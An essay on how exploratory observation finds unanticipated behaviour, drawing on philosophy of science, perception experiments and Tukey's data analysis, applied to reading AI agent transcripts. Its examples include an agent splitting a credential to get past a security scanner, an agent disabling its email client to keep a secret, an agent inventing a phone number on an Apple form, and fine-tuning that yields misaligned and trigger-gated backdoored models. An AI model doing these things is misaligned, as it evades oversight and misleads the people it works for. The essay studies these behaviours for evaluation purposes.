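A person reading transcripts may be no better than test scores at revealing a behavior nobody had in mind. She has a limited set of concepts and may overlook a behavior she has no word for. Open-ended observation would then have the same gap as the tests and take much longer. Philosophers of science have argued since at least the 1930s about whether looking without a hypothesis can produce a new idea. In related experiments, psychologists have tested what people notice while looking for something else.

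### Where an idea comes from and whether it holds up

In 1938 the philosopher Hans Reichenbach separated the context of discovery, which covers how a scientist arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, which covers how the scientist shows that it holds up. He left discovery to psychology and considered only justification a task for philosophy. A common illustration is the chemist August Kekulé. *A hypothesis is a liability* (Yanai and Lercher, 2020) retells how, while looking into a fireplace one evening in 1862, he imagined a molecular snake biting its own tail and concluded that benzene is a ring. The vision belongs to the context of discovery because it is how Kekulé got the idea, not why chemists accept it.

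The distinction protects exploratory research from the criticism that a finding came from an unsystematic search. If someone who is bored and scrolling at random notices that an agent invented a phone number, the agent still invented it, and a later test can measure how often agents do this. But the distinction doesn't show that scrolling at random is a good way to find such behaviors.

Karl Popper, who also distinguished how ideas originate from how they are tested, doubted that an inquiry could start with observation. He once told a group of physics students in Vienna to take pencil and paper, observe carefully and write down what they observed. They asked what he wanted them to observe. Popper concluded that the command "Observe!" is empty on its own, because an observer needs a chosen object, a task or an interest.

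Someone given ten thousand transcripts and told only to "read" would have the same trouble, because she could look at the spelling, the number of tool calls or how polite the agent was. In practice, readers know they are looking for things the agent's owner might mind, or for ways in which a new model differs from the old one. That interest is enough to answer Popper, and it doesn't require a list of behaviors in advance.

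Popper also gave an example that supports the other side. A man who walks into an unexpected step realizes only then that he had been expecting level ground. He had never put the expectation into words, and he didn't need a description of the step to be surprised by it.

### Seeing with a theory

Norwood Russell Hanson argued in 1958 that what people observe depends on the theories they hold. He imagined the astronomers Tycho Brahe and Johannes Kepler on a hill at dawn. The same light reaches both men's eyes, but Tycho, who believes the sun circles the earth, sees the sun climbing, while Kepler sees the horizon turning away from a stationary sun.

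This effect can easily occur when people read transcripts. A reader who knows nothing about security might see only untidy text handling in the transcript of the OpenAI agent that split up a credential, while an engineer who knows how security scanners work would see an attempt to get past one.

Hanson's claim can be taken too far. If people could see only what their theories allowed, observation could never surprise them or give them a reason to change a theory. Even with different theories, Tycho and Kepler can agree that the gap between the sun and the horizon is growing.

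Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that discovering a new sort of thing requires recognizing both that something is there and what it is, and that a long time can pass between the two. Astronomers recorded the planet Uranus at least seventeen times between 1690 and 1781 and took it for a star. One of them saw it on four nights in a row in 1769 without noticing that it moved. William Herschel, who had a better telescope, noticed that it looked too large for a star. He then found that it moved, and announced a new comet. Astronomers spent months trying to fit a comet's orbit to it before Anders Lexell suggested that it was a planet.

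Earlier astronomers had already recorded observations of Uranus, much as a developer may already have a new behavior recorded in old transcripts. Herschel noticed the object but called it a comet, and correcting the mistake took more observations and someone else's calculation. People who read transcripts should probably expect their first labels for a new behavior to need similar correction.

### How Dufay found two kinds of electricity

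Friedrich Steinle, a historian of science, argued in 1997 that philosophers had paid too much attention to experiments that test theories. Where a field has no settled concepts, experimenters often vary one condition after another to learn which ones matter. They look for regularities and for concepts they can use to describe them. Steinle called this exploratory experimentation. It differs from Popper's bare observation because the experimenter keeps changing conditions, and from a test because she doesn't predict the results.

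The French chemist Charles Dufay worked in this way in the 1730s. Experimenters already knew that rubbed glass and amber attract light objects and sometimes repel them. Dufay rubbed and warmed many materials and found that most, apart from metals, could be made electric. He also concluded that an electrified body attracts an object that has no electricity, passes some on when they touch, and then repels it. A rubbed glass tube and a piece of gold leaf followed this rule every time.

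He then took a leaf that the glass was repelling and brought a rubbed piece of copal, a hard resin, close to it. The leaf went straight to the copal, although both were electric and by his rule should have moved apart.

Dufay tried other materials in place of the copal. Rock crystal behaved like glass, while amber and sealing wax behaved like copal. He concluded that there are two electricities, which he called vitreous and resinous, and that each repels its own kind and attracts the other.

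| Gold leaf electrified by | Near rubbed glass | Near rubbed copal |
|---|---|---|
| Glass | Moves away | Moves closer |
| Copal | Moves closer | Moves away |

Dufay was not looking for a second electricity, and his rule did not allow for one. So an investigation can reveal a category that nobody had in mind. But Dufay needed the rule to recognize that the result was unexpected. The oldest known fact about electricity was that rubbed things attract light objects, so a person without the rule would have seen nothing odd when the leaf flew to the copal.

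Dufay discovered the two kinds of electricity by testing different materials until he could sort them into two groups. The surprise alone wasn't enough, because one leaf moving the wrong way could have meant damp air or a peculiar piece of resin. Later experimenters kept his division into two kinds but dropped his names for them. He had described the groups imperfectly, since glass turned out to take on either kind, depending on its surface and on what rubs it.

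AI agents are well suited to this procedure because a researcher can restart one from nearly the same point with a single thing changed. With the agent that disabled its own email client to keep a secret, she could add a tool for deleting one message, have a different person ask for secrecy, or swap the model, and run each version twenty times. If only adding the tool changes the behavior, the behavior belongs in a category about tools. If the agent does it only for certain people, it belongs in a category about whom the agent obeys.

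Three philosophers of biology developed Steinle's idea. Richard Burian, who introduced the term independently of Steinle, studied the embryologist Jean Brachet, who used stains to find out where nucleic acids occur in cells before anyone knew what they did there. Laura Franklin wrote about instruments that measure thousands of genes at once, so that biologists no longer have to use a hypothesis to pick a few in advance. Kenneth Waters distinguished experiments directed by a theory from experiments merely informed by theories. In the first kind, the experimenter uses the theory to predict a result and runs the experiment to see whether it occurs. In the second, she relies on theories to choose materials, build instruments and interpret readings, but not to predict what she will find.

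Brachet's staining relied on knowledge of chemistry, and a reader of transcripts likewise relies on what she knows about language models, command lines and office life. Under Waters's distinction, her reading is informed by theory, and it would be directed by theory only if she were checking for a behavior she had already described. Observation can therefore depend on theory, as Hanson argued, and still reveal something no theory had described.

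### Red spades and black hearts

Historical cases have a selection problem. Historians write about Dufay because he noticed, but many others may have seen gold leaf behave oddly and forgotten about it. In experiments on noticing, researchers at least count the people who miss things.

Bruner and Postman (1949), in *On the Perception of Incongruity*, flashed playing cards to 28 students at Harvard and Radcliffe. Each student saw five cards, of which one to four had the wrong color for their suit, such as a red six of spades or a black four of hearts. The first flash of each card lasted 10 milliseconds, and the experimenters asked the student after every flash what they had seen. They lengthened the flashes, up to a full second, until the student had named the card correctly twice in a row.

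The students took 28 milliseconds on average to recognize a normal card and 114 to recognize an altered one. They recognized every normal card within 350 milliseconds, but after a second they still had not recognized about a tenth of the altered ones. All but one of the 28 students reported at least one altered card as a normal one, correcting either its color or its suit. One student called a black three of hearts the three of spades 44 times in a row.

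Some students went through a stage in which they said that something was wrong with the card but could not say what. Six of them mistook black hearts for spades, or red spades for hearts, and complained that the symbols were upside down. Four of the six later identified the card correctly, and two never did. The complaint was accurate, since hearts do point the opposite way from spades, but the orientation was not what made the card unusual. These students noticed that something was there well before they knew what it was, which is the distinction Kuhn draws, here occurring within a few seconds. Kuhn used this experiment to illustrate how scientists react to anomalies.

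The students also got faster. They needed 360 milliseconds to recognize an altered card if it was the first card they saw, 230 if they had already recognized one altered card, and 84 if they had recognized two or three. Practice with normal cards did not help. Bruner and Postman admit that their design can't fully separate practice from expectation, but learning that cards could be altered seems to have made later altered cards easier to recognize, even though the students didn't know which card would be altered next.

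Later work supports part of this. Kempen, Hermans and colleagues, in *The word-frequency effect and incongruity perception*, repeated the experiment in the 1960s with another 28 students. They used properly printed cards, because Bruner and Postman had used poster paint and never quite matched the red. The students reported altered cards as ordinary ones, and became confused, about as often as before. But none of them reported the in-between colors, such as purple and rusty black, that half of the original students had reported on red spades and clubs. Kempen and colleagues concluded that expectation affects what people report but has no real effect on what they see. An entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, *On the Perception of Incongruity*, lists a 2011 re-examination by Horner and Tung with a mixed outcome, and quotes them as saying that their findings do not fit "an interpretation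 of resistance to incongruities".

So people may not actively resist the unexpected. This may not matter much for reading transcripts, since an odd behavior that a reader records as ordinary is lost either way. A more serious limit is that the students already had all the words they needed. "Red six of spades" is an unexpected combination of familiar parts. Many new agent behaviors are probably like that too, but the experiment doesn't show whether people can recognize a behavior that needs a new concept.

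### Radiologists who were looking for something else

In 2013 Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe had 24 radiologists search five sets of chest scans for lung nodules, which are small abnormal growths. The last set also contained a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists missed it, and eye tracking showed that more than half of those twenty had looked straight at it. All 25 participants without medical training also missed it. Hults, Ding and colleagues (2024) describe the study in *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of fourteen papers on medical workers who miss things in plain view.

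Radiologists may be right to ignore a gorilla in a lung scan, since it has no medical significance. Williams, Carrigan and colleagues (2021), in *The invisible breast cancer*, therefore used abnormalities that a radiologist should report. Fifty radiologists searched for lung nodules in several scans, the last of which also showed a 9.1-centimeter breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Thirty-three missed the mass and fifteen missed the lymph nodes. Williams and colleagues then gave the same scan to thirty other radiologists, of whom only one missed the mass and three missed the lymph nodes.

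The second group had a checklist of possible findings that included "a breast mass," so the comparison shows how much it helps to name a thing. It is weaker support for reading without a narrow task than it first appears. The second group also worked online and saw two scans instead of seven, which may have helped a little. A developer could fairly cite the study as a reason to lengthen the list of behaviors it tests for.

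Two other studies in the review come closer to testing reading without a list, and neither result is very encouraging. Garg and colleagues took brain scans from 60 patients with known lesions. Radiologists doing a routine read missed lesions in 21 patients, while two radiologists told to look for that kind of lesion found at least one in 55.5 patients on average. In a survey by De Cassai and colleagues, 699 anesthesiologists and trainees worked through five simulated cases, one of which included an X-ray with a gorilla's head in the shadow of the heart. When asked at the end for any comments on that case, 34 of them, about 5%, mentioned an animal or an abnormality in the shadow.

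A targeted search, then, will probably find more instances of an already described behavior than an open reading will. Open reading is worth the time only if it finds behaviors that are not on the list. The survey also suggests that people report very little when asked a single open question at the end of a demanding task. An evaluator who scores a transcript on twenty behaviors and then reaches a box marked "anything else?" is in much the same position as the anesthesiologists.

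More experienced readers may or may not be better at noticing the unexpected. In a simulated traffic stop that Hults and colleagues mention, about 58% of police trainees missed a gun on the dashboard, compared with a third of experienced officers. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, found the opposite: fingerprint analysts were more likely than novices to miss a large gorilla in a print. They take this as a sign of skill, because experts have learned to filter out what is irrelevant. The results may differ because the gun was relevant to the officers' job and the gorilla was irrelevant to the analysts', but two studies are weak evidence. It seems sensible to include a few novices among the readers, since they haven't yet learned what to ignore.

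### A gorilla in the data

The biologists Yanai and Lercher studied the same problem with data instead of pictures. They made up a dataset with the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each had taken on one day, with separate files for men and women. Plotting steps against body mass index showed a waving gorilla. One group of students received three hypotheses to consider: that men and women differ in their average number of steps, that steps and body mass index are negatively correlated in women, and that they are positively correlated in men. These students also had to say whether they could conclude anything else. The other group only had to say what they concluded from the data.

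Of the 14 students without a hypothesis, 9 (64%) found the gorilla, compared with 5 of the 19 (26%) with hypotheses. Yanai and Lercher write that the first group was "almost *five* times more likely" to find it, but that figure is an odds ratio. The percentage who found it was about two and a half times as high in the first group.

The study is small. Yanai and Lercher report P = 0.034, which is the one-sided value for these counts. A two-sided version of the same test gives about 0.04. If one of the nine successful students in the group without a hypothesis had missed the gorilla, the one-sided value would have been 0.076. The statisticians Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and Quentin Gronau reanalyzed the data in a Bayesian Spectacles blog post, *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*. They found the results about six times more probable if a hypothesis makes students miss the gorilla than if it has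 no effect, but only three times more probable if the effect could go in either direction. Someone who began with even odds would become about 86% confident in the one-directional claim. Wagenmakers and Gronau thought the claim plausible and wanted a larger experiment.

The design also has problems. The percentages cover only the 33 students who finished, while Yanai and Lercher count 44 when they include those who gave up early or never started. The odds of dropping out were about twice as high for students with hypotheses, though that could easily be chance (P = 0.21). Those students also had more work to do, because they had to answer three statistical questions, none of which required a plot. They may have run out of time or patience, and a group with three equally tedious chores and no hypothesis might have missed the gorilla just as often. This distinction may matter little to a team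 deciding how to read transcripts, since a long scoring form is both a chore and a list of hypotheses.

Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) go further in their published reply, *The data-hypothesis relationship*, arguing that nobody can explore data without a hypothesis. Even a hunch or the choice of a statistical tool counts as a "proto-hypothesis", because it determines what the researcher will treat as interesting. They compare this to a fishing expedition, where the choice of net implies a guess about the fish. They also point out that some discoveries depend on theory from the start. Physicists detected gravitational waves in 2015, for example, only because a long-standing hypothesis had led them to build extremely sensitive instruments.

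Felin and colleagues have two objections to the experiment itself. The first is that it works like a magician's trick, since the experimenters hide something, distract people, and then reveal what they missed. Yanai and Lercher (2021) seem right to reply, in *The data-hypothesis conversation*, that the experiment was meant to test whether a hypothesis would distract people.

The other objection does more damage. Everybody already knows what a gorilla looks like, so it is recognizable at once to anyone who plots the data, whereas a scientific discovery doesn't present itself so obligingly. Felin and colleagues compare the gorilla to a gorilla-shaped cloud, which is of no interest to a meteorologist. Yanai and Lercher reply that the gorilla was only a way to register whether students had plotted the data, which they regard as the first step in exploring it. This is a reasonable defense, but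 it narrows the result. The experiment is evidence that people with a list of questions are less likely to look at the data as a whole. It is not evidence about whether people who do look will recognize a category they have never met. (Others have since given the gorilla data to language models, which raises the same question about automated readers.)

Yanai and Lercher make the stronger case about the word "hypothesis". They use it to mean an idea that a researcher sets out to test, and their first paper had already said that she needs detailed knowledge of what is normal before anything can strike her as odd. If every expectation counts as a hypothesis, nobody explores without one, but the word no longer distinguishes a student who is checking three correlations from a student who is asking what is there. Similarly, a fishing net can catch a species its owner has never heard of. The size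 of the mesh limits which fish she can catch, but she doesn't have to name the species beforehand.

### Surprise without a name

The two sides then argued about a real discovery, and between them they explained how surprise works. Denis Noble, one of Felin's co-authors, is a physiologist who built mathematical models of the heartbeat. In the late 1970s his colleagues were studying an electric current in the heart's natural pacemaker. Its timing and voltage range almost exactly matched the existing model. But the model also predicted that the current would change direction when the voltage across the cell became negative enough, and it didn't. People in the lab called it the "funny" current. A year later team member Dario DiFrancesco showed that it came from a different class of channel, and he and Noble spent the next five years rebuilding the theory.

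Yanai and Lercher use the case to show that the data came first, since nobody had set out to test whether such a current existed. Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021), in *Data bias*, reply that many channels behave this way and that the current was strange only in light of the model. Both accounts can be true. The current violated an expectation based on the model, just as the gold leaf had violated Dufay's rule, but the model did not describe the new channel. The lab had so little idea what it was that "funny" was the best name they could find. The statistician Andrew Gelman similarly treats exploratory graphs as checks on a model that the analyst may never have written down.

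Observers need expectations to be surprised, but they don't need to have named the surprising behavior in advance. Someone reading transcripts without a list of categories can still find a new one if she knows enough about how the agent normally works. It would make sense to start with a batch of ordinary runs and the instructions and tools the agent was given.

Her expectations can also mislead her. Yanai and Lercher (2021) showed people a plot of invented data on wealth and happiness, in which the overall correlation was negative but the correlation within each age group was positive. Of the 119 people who expected a positive correlation, 42 concluded that there was one, compared with 7 of the 52 who expected a negative one. Someone who believes agents scheme will find scheming in an ambiguous transcript more often than a colleague who believes they are just clumsy. If two readers who disagree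 beforehand write their notes separately, the differences would at least make the effect of their expectations visible.

Some behaviors, perhaps including the notes to other agents, will go unnoticed because they don't conflict with any reader's expectations. Having readers with different backgrounds makes this less likely, but no number of readers can rule it out.

The form on which readers record what they see also matters. Bruner and Postman asked their students to report everything they saw or thought they saw, so their records include the students who said the symbols looked reversed. On a form that offered only the 52 standard cards, those students would have had to tick the four of spades. A reader of transcripts needs somewhere to note that a passage seems wrong before she can say why, and someone has to return to those passages later and start changing one thing at a time.

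## Exploratory data analysis and why a surprising pattern needs fresh data

John Tukey wanted people to explore numbers in roughly the way a reader notes an odd passage and comes back to it later. Tukey, who worked at Princeton University and Bell Labs, had already done influential work on confirmatory methods by 1960. In *The Future of Data Analysis*, Tukey (1962) complained that many statisticians began with a probability model, chose a number in it and looked for the best way to estimate that number, but seldom asked whether it was worth estimating. He wanted them to look for "wholly new questions", and in 1980 he was still arguing that finding the question is often more important than finding the answer.

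In the paper's best-known sentence, Tukey says that an approximate answer to the right question is better than an exact answer to the wrong one. The paper is difficult. Peng (2019), in *Tukey, Design Thinking, and Better Questions*, says he has reread it about once a year for 17 years, each time hoping to understand what Tukey was talking about.

### Display, subtract and look again

In exploratory data analysis, an analyst displays the data, subtracts the patterns she already understands, and examines what remains. She often finds another pattern to subtract, so she repeats the process.

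Tukey preferred to display data in a simple graph, which he said "specializes in providing indications of unexpected phenomena". *Principles and Procedures of Exploratory Data Analysis* (Behrens, 1997) gives an example from the psychologist Cyril Burt, who published the average intelligence scores of fathers and sons in several social classes. A table of the scores shows that they rise together, but on a graph the points lie so close to a straight line that Behrens doubts the data are genuine.

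Subtracting matters because the largest number in a table is often the least interesting. Suppose an analyst counts the tool calls that three agents make on each of three tasks (the numbers are invented).

| | Form | Email | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20 | 30 | 70 |
| Agent B | 30 | 40 | 80 |
| Agent C | 25 | 65 | 75 |

The 80 stands out, but coding takes every agent many calls, and agent B makes slightly more calls than agent A on everything. To remove these two effects, the analyst takes each entry, subtracts the average of its row and the average of its column, and adds back the average of the whole table:

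residual = entry − row average − column average + overall average

| | Form | Email | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 3.3 | −6.7 | 3.3 |
| Agent B | 3.3 | −6.7 | 3.3 |
| Agent C | −6.7 | 13.3 | −6.7 |

The 80 leaves a residual of only 3.3 in the second table, while agent C's email task stands out, so its transcript is the one to read first. Tukey complained that analysts usually stopped before looking at individual residuals. They squared the residuals and added them up, which here gives 400 and doesn't show which agent or task to investigate.

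### The App Store run

Exploratory data analysis can be tried on the record left by the agent that published an iPhone app. According to Kapoor and colleagues, the run cost about $991. Writing and submitting the app took $25 of that, and most of the rest was spent checking whether Apple had approved it. The team had set the agent to check every five minutes instead of the scaffold's usual thirty, or 2,880 times in ten days.

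The obvious explanation of the bill is that the agent checked very often for a long time. At one point the agent was spending $35 an hour, and ten days of checking at that rate would have cost $8,400. The actual bill was about an eighth of that. The obvious explanation therefore leaves a gap of more than $7,000, which raises the question of why checking became so cheap.

Partway through the wait, without being told to, the agent began handing the checks to subagents and keeping shorter daily memory files, and its running cost fell to $3 an hour. Kapoor and colleagues found this by reading the logs. The drop in cost alone could also have led someone to that part of the logs.

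The bill could not have led anyone to the invented phone number, because typing a false number into a form costs no more than typing a real one. Finding it would take a different display, such as a list of everything the agent told Apple, with the source of each item in a second column. The list would show that the agent wrote the privacy policy, the team supplied the account, and the phone number had no source. An analyst who made this list would see the problem immediately, but she would think of adding the second column only if she was already wondering whether the agent made things up.

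I suspect the main difficulty in applying Tukey's method to transcripts is that each way of laying out the text hides something. For numbers, a few standard graphs suit almost any question. The team monitored the agent's progress once a day but didn't notice the phone number until later. Kapoor and colleagues think the logs may contain other interesting things they haven't found, and they have released the logs so others can look.

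### Indications and conclusions

Tukey called a pattern found through exploration an indication, and he distinguished it from a conclusion. He wrote that physicists were used to "praying over" their data, looking at the same measurements from many points of view. They could do this because they treated the results as something to test in another experiment. He wanted other fields to have the same freedom, alongside analyses planned in advance.

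He also warned against the opposite mistake of ignoring a pattern because a cautious test did not confirm it. Such a pattern may still deserve a follow-up study. The phone number, for example, would have been discarded by an evaluator who required a p-value for every observation.

Tukey often compared exploration to detective work and confirmation to a trial. Behrens points out that the comparison fails in one respect, because a witness who first made the police suspicious can also testify in court, but a scientist can't use the same data to form a hypothesis and to confirm it. He quotes the philosopher Ronald Giere, who reasons that if a hypothesis was built to fit certain facts, those facts "had no chance of refuting the hypothesis".

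*Data dredging is the Dionysian soul of science* (2018) calls exploratory data analysis Tukey's "approving term for data dredging", and intends this as praise. The usual complaint about dredging is that anyone who looks at enough things will find something. How often this happens is easy to calculate.

### A hundred features

Suppose a developer has twenty transcripts from an old model and twenty from a new one. She compares them on a hundred features, such as length, number of apologies and how often the agent rereads a file. She tests each feature with a 5% false alarm rate, meaning that if the models don't differ on it, the test will still show a difference one time in twenty.

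Now suppose the models behave identically and the features are independent of one another. The chance that all hundred tests correctly report nothing is 0.95 multiplied by itself a hundred times, so

P(at least one false alarm) = 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%

On average she will find five differences, none of them real. If she picks the most striking one and tests it again on new runs, the chance of another false alarm is only 5%. She chose the feature before the new runs existed, so she could not have picked it for showing a difference in them.

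Real models usually do differ on some features. Suppose ten of the hundred features really differ and each test detects a real difference 80% of the time.

| | Real differences | False alarms | Share that is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first look | 8 | 4.5 | 36% |
| After a retest on new runs | 6.4 | 0.2 | 3% |

On average, the retest misses 1.6 real differences, and it removes nearly all the false ones. The new runs will also give her a better estimate of how large the differences are, since a feature that stood out the first time probably did so partly by luck.

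She could instead make the first test stricter. Dividing the 5% by the number of features, so that each has to pass at 0.05%, keeps the chance of any false alarm just under 5% without new data. But this will miss more of the real differences, and unlike a test on new runs, it requires her to know that she looked at a hundred features. Someone reading transcripts doesn't have such a number, because she can't count all the things she would have found interesting if they had turned up, such as the agent's tone, its choice of file names or an odd pause.

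A developer can often produce another twenty transcripts by the next morning. If new runs are too expensive, she can set aside half the transcripts before anyone reads them and use that half for the test. Behrens recommends the same for any large dataset.

Fresh data helps researchers avoid mistaking a chance pattern for a real one, but it doesn't protect against a fault that the old and new runs share. With the faulty CORE-Bench grader, Anthropic could have repeated the evaluation many times and kept getting a score near 42%. A pattern that recurs in new runs may still come from the environment they share, so it is worth changing the task or the scaffold too.

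### Writing the test down first

Even with new data, a researcher can fool herself. If she hasn't decided beforehand what counts as an invented contact detail, she can pick whichever definition gives a clearer result. In *False-Positive Psychology* (2011), Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn simulated a researcher who could choose between two outcome measures, add more participants, adjust for gender and drop one of three conditions. Although there was no real effect, she found a "significant" one 61% of the time, against a nominal false alarm rate of 5%.

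Preregistration is meant to remove this freedom. Before collecting the data, researchers file a dated document with their hypothesis, the amount of data they will collect and the analysis they will run. Some evidence suggests that this changes results. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined large trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome beforehand. Medicine changed in other ways over those years, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

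Critics mostly accept that preregistration limits flexibility, but deny that this makes the science good. Aba Szollosi and colleagues, in *Is Preregistration Worthwhile?* (2020), argue that it doesn't improve a weak theory, and that researchers may come to treat a registered plan as a mark of quality. An evaluator could preregister a plan to measure an agent's honesty by counting how often it writes "honestly", but registering the plan wouldn't make the count a valid measure.

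In *Exploratory Hypothesis Tests Can Be More Compelling Than Confirmatory Hypothesis Tests* (2022), Mark Rubin and Chris Donkin argue that exploratory tests, meaning unplanned tests of hypotheses the researcher formed after seeing the results, can be more convincing than confirmatory ones. In their view, someone who has publicly committed to a prediction has a motive to see it succeed that someone without a prediction lacks. A researcher can also adapt an unplanned analysis to problems that arose during the study, and can look for the best explanation of everything she saw instead of checking one prediction.

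These advantages are real, and the last is especially useful for studying agents, because something nearly always goes wrong in a long run. A plan for the App Store study that did not cover crashed software or lost credentials would have been useless within days. But finding the best explanation of a record does not show that the explanation is true.

Kapoor and colleagues had told the agent that they would judge it on avoidable requests for help, and they suggest that this may have encouraged it to invent a phone number instead of asking for one. This explanation is sensible, and it isn't circular in the way Giere describes, because someone who had never seen the invented number could still see that such an instruction might have this effect. But the agent may also have assumed the phone number field was a formality. Or it may have asked about the credentials only because it remembered having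 had some, whereas it had never had a phone number. All three explanations fit the single transcript about equally well, and rereading it won't distinguish between them.

Preregistration also works a little differently when data is so easy to collect. A psychologist who has registered a study of 500 people has probably not run it already, but an evaluator could run an agent 500 times over a weekend, see what happens and register the prediction on Monday. The registration date is therefore very weak evidence that the prediction came before the data. But another team can rerun the study just as easily if it has the prompts, the scaffold and access to the same model. For agents, I would trust a repetition by people with no stake in the result more than a registration without a repetition.

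### Gelman's objection

Andrew Gelman thinks the contrast between exploratory and confirmatory analysis is largely a historical accident. In *Exploratory and confirmatory data analysis* (2010), he writes that people associate confirmation with p-values and exploration with graphs, although both are ways of checking a model. He later made the point more bluntly in *“Exploratory data analysis” and “confirmatory data analysis” are the same thing*. A pattern is unexpected only if it differs from what some model predicts, so an analyst who notices one has compared the data with a model.

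In symbols, write y for the data, y* for data that the model might have produced instead, and T for some feature, such as the longest pause in a run. A model check asks how often

T(y*) ≥ T(y)

If the model almost never produces a pause as long as the real one, something is wrong with the model. In a confirmatory test the analyst computes the statistic T and reports the probability, while in an exploratory analysis she makes a similar comparison by eye from a plot.

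Gelman concludes that analysts should make the model behind their expectations as explicit as they can, because clearer assumptions make problems easier to find. He also thinks they should keep exploring after fitting a model, instead of drawing a few graphs at the start and then moving on to the "real" analysis.

He seems right about this, but it doesn't remove the need for fresh data. The two kinds of analysis may make the same comparison and still differ in when the analyst chose T. If she chose the longest pause because it looked strange in y, it will naturally look extreme in y. She would have avoided this bias by choosing it before seeing y.

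Gelman has an answer to the problem of multiple comparisons too, which he calls partial pooling. Instead of making each test stricter, the analyst estimates all hundred differences together and pulls each one towards the average, pulling harder when the data is noisy. Say the average is zero, σ is the typical error in one measured difference, and τ is the typical size of the true differences. The adjusted estimate is

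adjusted difference = measured difference × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

If the true differences are typically half the size of the errors, the multiplier is 0.2. A difference of two standard errors, which would usually count as significant, shrinks to only 0.4 standard errors. Shrinking the differences is arguably better than a yes-or-no test because it also corrects the exaggerated size of the lucky findings. But it needs the full set of comparisons, which a reader of transcripts doesn't have.

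A method published in 2009 by Andreas Buja, Dianne Cook and colleagues can test a surprising pattern in a graph without anyone having to specify the pattern beforehand. They hide a graph of the real data among nineteen graphs of data simulated from a model in which nothing interesting happens. Someone who hasn't seen the data then picks the graph that looks most different. If the model is right, she has a one-in-twenty chance of picking the real one, so a correct pick is evidence against the model at the 5% level.

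Evaluators could do the same with transcripts by hiding one run of a new model among nineteen runs of the old one, all on the same task. If several readers working separately pick out the new model's run, it differs in some way that people can see. Evaluators can plan this test in advance even though the reading itself is open-ended. They would still have to work out what the difference is, and it might be only a trivial change in writing style.

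### One case, a rate and a cause

The log shows that the agent typed the phone number, and the arithmetic about false alarms gives no reason to doubt that, however many other things the readers looked at. Kapoor and colleagues can also be sure the number was invented, because it is reserved for use in fiction. One sound case is enough to show that something has happened at least once, and more data can't overturn that conclusion.

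Someone should check that the log of a case is accurate, that the agent and not the scaffold or a person took the action, and that the description doesn't go beyond the record. For example, the description can say that the agent entered a number that nobody gave it, but not that the agent lied to avoid losing points, because that adds a motive.

Claims about rates need more cases, and this also applies to the main result of the App Store run. The agent published an app in its only attempt. An agent that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 5% chance of doing that, so at the usual 5% significance level the run rules out only success rates below 5%. Kapoor and colleagues say that a single success may show that a task is feasible but reveal little about a typical attempt. They recommend reporting, where possible, how often agents succeed over many attempts or per dollar spent.

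A single failure also doesn't show how often an agent fails. An agent that invents a phone number in one run might invent contact details in nearly every run or in one run out of twenty. The case studies in *Agents of Chaos* have the same limit.

A claim about cause needs a comparison, usually one that the researcher arranges. To test Kapoor and colleagues' explanation for the phone number, researchers could give every agent the same task and tell all of them that it is an evaluation, but tell only half that requests for help will count against them. If the true rates at which agents invent a number were 50% and 20%, forty runs in each group would detect the difference about four times in five. Reaching the end of Apple's form costs about $25, so all eighty runs would cost about $2,000, roughly twice as much as the original run. The researchers would need to use a copy of the form, because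 submitting eighty test apps would be unfair to Apple.

| Claim | What it needs |
|---|---|
| An agent has invented a phone number | One accurate log |
| Agents invent contact details in about a third of such runs | Many runs, counted by a rule fixed beforehand |
| They do it because requests for help lower their score | Runs with and without that instruction |

### Emergent misalignment

One finding about language models has gone through all three stages. *Emergent Misalignment*, published in February 2025 by Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues, reports something the researchers found by accident. They had been studying whether models can describe what they learned from fine-tuning, which is extra training of a finished model on a small dataset. One of their datasets taught models to write insecure code. When the researchers asked these models about themselves, some answers were disturbing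 and had nothing to do with code.

For a proper experiment, they then fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole, without mentioning it. They asked the fine-tuned model ordinary questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world or what to do when bored. Some of its answers praised Hitler, said that AIs should enslave humans or suggested taking a dangerous dose of pills. On eight questions the researchers had selected, about 20% of the model's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

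That established that the behavior exists and gave a rate for those eight questions, but selected questions may well give an inflated rate. On a wider set of questions that the researchers had preregistered, the effect still appeared, but at a rate of about 6%, a third of the rate on the first eight.

The cause was less obvious. The odd behavior might come from fine-tuning on any code, or only from fine-tuning on insecure code. Betley and colleagues trained more models to find out which.

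| Fine-tuning data | Explanation it tests | Misaligned answers to the eight questions |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, given without warning | | About 20% |
| Secure code for similar requests | Any training on code has this effect | None or almost none |
| The same insecure code, but the user asks for it for a legitimate reason, such as a security class | The code itself has this effect | None or almost none |
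| Compliance with harmful requests | The model has merely stopped refusing | Far fewer than with insecure code |

The third row is the most informative because the assistant's code was identical to that in the first row and only the user's reason for wanting it had changed. The model was apparently learning something from the assistant slipping bad code to a person who hadn't asked for it, which researchers could not have discovered by rereading the first strange answers.

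The researchers also trained a version that wrote insecure code only when the user's message contained a particular marker. This version gave misaligned answers about half the time when the marker was present and almost never when it was absent, so a tester who didn't know about the marker could have asked the same questions many times and found nothing wrong.

Results like these tend to look obvious in hindsight, so before publishing, the team surveyed other researchers. The survey mixed the real results into a long list of plausible ones and asked how surprising each would be. Respondents found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. This precaution takes little effort, and anyone with an odd finding could copy it. It measures whether experts expected the result, which is not quite the same as whether anyone had thought of it, since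 the respondents were reading a description the team had already written.

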